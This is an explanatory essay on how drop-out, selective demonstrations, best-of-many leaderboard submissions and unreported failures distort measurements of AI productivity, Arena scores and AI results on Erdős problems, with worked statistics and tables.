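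For example, the 15 quickest tasks developers finished with AI might average 20 minutes, the next 65 tasks 60 minutes and the 15 slowest 180 minutes. The 80 tasks developers finished without AI might average 80 minutes.

| Tasks counted in the AI group | Average time with AI | Compared with 80 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 | 72.6 minutes | 9% less |
| 80, dropping the 15 slowest | 52.5 minutes | 34% less |
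| 80, dropping the 15 quickest | 82.5 minutes | 3% more |

Apart from chance error, the effect on tasks that developers would finish with or without AI is between a 34% saving and a 3% loss. These bounds do not cover tasks that developers finish only with AI, where it may be most useful.

The assumption is called monotonicity, and it fails if AI makes developers abandon some tasks that they would have finished by hand, which could happen if an agent damages the code so badly that its user gives up. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that monotonicity is sometimes doubtful and that the bounds are often too wide to be informative. He proposes a weaker version of the assumption and a restriction on the shape of the outcome distribution. Lee also showed that applying the method separately to groups of similar cases can narrow the bounds. METR could do this by grouping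 tasks by their forecast length.

Drop-out was too small to explain the result of METR's first trial. Developers finished 136 of 142 tasks with AI allowed and 110 of 117 without it, so Lee's method would remove only two or three of the 136. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the tasks proved too hard, but Becker and colleagues reviewed these and found no sign that developers dropped them because of whether AI was allowed. Among developers who left no assigned tasks unfinished, the slowdown was 21%.

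If the outcome is success or failure, researchers can keep everyone in the analysis and count those who leave as failures. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a trial that randomly gave some of 153 novices access to AI as well as the internet for laboratory work. They advertised at Boston-area universities, on social media and at community events, and accepted only people who were available for all eight weeks and willing to be in either group. They paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. Turning away people who refused random assignment could not unbalance the groups, but it limited the range of people the result applies to. Of those who took part, 81% were undergraduates. The researchers also set the tasks, so participants could not withhold the ones they most wanted AI for.

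Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many of the 39 sessions, 13 of them from the AI group and 12 from the other. The main analysis included all 25 as non-completers. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who met the attendance rule, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The first comparison is more trustworthy because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. The second excludes a similar number of people from each group, but the non-completers in the AI group may have differed from those in the other group.

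### Redesigning the trial

METR listed six ways to keep studying AI's effect on productivity. It named the main drawbacks of questionnaires and of assigning whole developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. The other drawbacks in the table are inferences from how the designs work.

| Design | What it would fix | What it would worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or leave tasks unfinished | Higher cost per hour, and a short burst may not resemble normal work |
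| Records of ordinary AI use | Includes people who would never work without AI | No random assignment, so users choose when AI is involved |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and nobody has to give up AI | Relies on people's unreliable estimates of their own gains |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The task may not represent their real work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | No human participants to refuse or drop out | Does not measure how much people gain |
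| Assigning each developer to AI for all tasks or none | Less choosing of tasks around the coin flip | More developers refuse, and the estimate is less precise |

METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, so people who refuse to work without it had no reason to stay away. But the pilot covered only one task, and it had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped compared with no AI.

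## Which benchmark scores, demonstrations and discoveries get published

METR published its trial results even when it thought they were unreliable. People who demonstrate an AI system can instead run it until it does something impressive and show only that run.

If one try succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 2%, someone who makes 35 tries has a slightly better than even chance of at least one success to show, and someone who makes 100 has an 87% chance. Likewise, if a model gets a certain kind of question right 98% of the time, a critic who asks it 100 such questions has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to post online.

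Readers who know how many tries a sample took can infer something about how often the model produces one that good. When OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019, it printed the number of tries beside its samples. The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, took ten tries. If only one try in 200 produced something that good, ten tries would have had about a 5% chance of including one, so the true rate was probably higher than one in 200.

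In a well-known demonstration from January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 on a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, they had been giving the model batches of problems since December and had learned to word their prompts so that it would treat a problem as easier than it was. On Christmas morning, Barreto had announced a solution to problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. The demonstration came without a count of the problems the pair tried, so nobody can calculate their success rate.

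The false alarm over problem 333 points to another risk, which is that searching many attempts for a success also turns up the most convincing failures. Suppose a model solves 20 of 1,000 problems, and a checker wrongly accepts only 2% of the other 980 answers. About half of the roughly 40 accepted answers are then wrong.

### Picking the best of many scores

Companies can select among scores in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

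If a company tests several variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will tend to be too high even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. The highest score among 27 equally good variants will be too high by 2.0 standard errors on average. Under the formula used in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an Arena score has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000. The best of 27 would therefore score about 13 points too high with 3,000 votes each, and 22 with 1,000.

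In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Arena shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Their data covered 2 million Arena contests and 243 public models. To find private models, they also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 in which they asked the unnamed models who had trained them. Google had 10 private variants in that period, and no academic laboratory had any. According to the paper's conference abstract, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

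The researchers did not have the private variants' scores, so they could not calculate how much Meta had gained. Instead they experimented with models from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs many of the researchers. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so part of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

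LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical models had overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals do overlap, and chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. But this does not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that chance variation. With intervals that wide, the higher of two scores for the same model would be about 6 points too high on average.

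### Lucky scores and better models

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a company testing variants of differing quality and found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for only 10. LMArena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' formula for identical variants gives 18 points for that case, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact expected maximum is 14 points, close to LMArena's figure.

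LMArena's supporting note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the simulation of differing variants did not separate variants that came first because they were better from those that came first because they were lucky. It also argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. The table separates the effects of quality and luck for a company that tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. The left column gives the standard deviation of the variants' true scores.

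| Spread in true quality | Winner's expected lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

LMArena is right that only the last column is an error in the winner's score. The real part of the gain still affects comparisons between companies, because a company that tests 27 variants has more chances to find one that Arena's voters like than a company that enters a single model. That advantage may not carry over to other uses. LMArena replied that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. This reply addresses the charge of secrecy better than it addresses the finding that academic laboratories had no private models.

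In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) dropped the ten-variant threshold, so the score of any model tested anonymously before release now counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes do not share the selection error, but if Arena adds them to the old ones, they dilute it only gradually. After 3,000 old votes and 2,000 fresh ones, about 8 points of a 13-point lead that came from luck would remain.

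Developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before testing ends. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, but Arena has not adopted this proposal.

A company can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models each win five of ten benchmarks, each company can publish only the five its own model won. The choice matters more when developers have tuned a model to one test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and measured them on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought limited benefits on other tasks. A company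 could therefore report the doubled win rate and leave out the benchmarks on which its model barely improved.

### AI results on open mathematical problems

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in January that reports of AI solving open problems suffer from a strong reporting bias. People have little reason to report that an AI tool failed on a problem, and when they do, fewer people share the news. He recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website where Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failures as well as successes. The website counts a problem as solved when a model claims to have solved it, so its raw totals may be too high. Tao estimated that the true success rate on Erdős problems is about one or two percent. With more than 600 of the problems open, that would still mean roughly 6 to 12 solutions, mostly to the easier ones.

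Later efforts with a known number of problems had varied results.

| Attempt | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, reported January 2026 | 700 | 4, plus 9 with forgotten earlier solutions | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, reported May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9% |

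The rows do not form a trend line because they differ in how hard the problems were, how much computing the models used and what counted as a solution. For example, the nine successes in DeepMind's second effort were formal statements that covered seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, regard only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved.

OpenAI's announcements show how much a success rate depends on which problems are counted. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" and said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer,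 2026) reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it posed. A reader who knew only the 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement would have expected far more.

### What FrontierMath Erdős measures

Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, built their benchmark to avoid reporting bias. They fixed a list of 68 conjectures in August 2026 and reported the outcome for all of them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

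Fixed rules left little room for favourable choices afterwards. Astra also disproved the first problem on Erdős's list, which dates from 1931, but a stand-in price had let it spend $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. In repeated attempts, Astra solved one of its two counted problems six times out of six and the other four out of four, so those successes were not luck.

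The repeated attempts show a limit of the formula for k tries. Astra succeeded in 14 of 192 completed attempts (about 7%) on conjectures that it tried more than once, including extra runs with larger budgets. If every attempt had independently had a 7% chance, Astra would have solved about 13 conjectures. It solved only five, because most of its successes were on conjectures it had already solved, and all 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. Trying again helps mainly on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

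The benchmark's list is a selected sample, so the 3% score is not a success rate for open problems in general. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their difficulty and interest from a site with 652 open problems. He also had to leave out problems that AI had already solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives his rough estimate that three to five of those were of similar calibre to the ones he chose. If the list had included four of these and Astra had solved them all, it would have scored 6 out of 72, or 8%.

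Requiring a Lean proof lowers the score further. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct argument and use up its budget before finishing the formal version.

The 3% figure is therefore probably too low for ordinary Erdős problems. The direction of the error is less clear for mathematics as a whole, because Erdős's problems lie mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That share, a quarter, is not comparable with a benchmark score, because it combines everyone's attempts,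 made with unknown budgets.

### What unreported failures can and cannot change

A correct proof shows that the capability exists, however many failures went unreported, whereas luck can inflate a leaderboard score. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 while working with internal Claude models. A thousand failed attempts at other problems would not make that proof less correct, but they would matter to someone estimating how often such attempts succeed, what a success costs or how many fields the capability extends to.

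Cost estimates that leave out failed or more expensive attempts can be too low by a factor of hundreds. Astra's cheapest disproof of one Erdős conjecture cost $47, and a report of that run alone would be accurate. But Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on all its attempts to solve five conjectures, about $44,000 each. The benchmark run was cheaper, at roughly $10,000 per solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the total cost per published result was about 11 times higher than that.

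Breadth is harder to judge from successes alone. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, though they say this isn't true of the unit distance conjecture and two others. Someone who had seen only those three might have thought AI could already solve most famous problems in the field. OpenAI's October results cover most broad areas of mathematics, which is much better evidence of breadth, but calculating a success rate for each area would also require counting the failures in it.

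### Logs, fixed problems and permanent scores

A public log of every attempt would show the total number of attempts, which is missing now. The log would still have a selection problem if only some people recorded their attempts. It would also need a rule for what counts as one attempt, because a single request can start many parallel searches, and a person may rewrite a prompt several times before recording a failure. OpenAI's October release gave the total number of problems but included the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

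Fixing the problems in advance prevents people from choosing them based on the results. For the First Proof challenge in early 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems that they had solved but not published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described running an internal model on all ten, but The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported a "chaotic sprint" in which people's prompting broke the rules. Someone who reads an answer before deciding whether to ask again is still selecting among attempts.

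Adamczewski and Bloom recount that the organisers did the testing for First Proof's second round. Referees passed an answer from at least one of the four AI systems on 7 of the 10 problems. This result also takes the best of four systems on each problem, so it is consistent with anywhere from 7 to 28 of the 39 submissions passing. A fixed list of problems also becomes a less reliable test over time, because later models may learn published solutions during training. Epoch AI plans to address this by comparing models only on problems that nobody had solved before the models' training data ended.

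A ban on withdrawing scores would reveal how many variants a company had entered on a leaderboard. Companies could still compare variants on private tests beforehand and enter only the winner, so some of the selection would still be hidden. Singh and colleagues also suggested limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. With 3,000 votes each, the best of three equally good variants would score about 5 points too high, compared with 13 for the best of 27.
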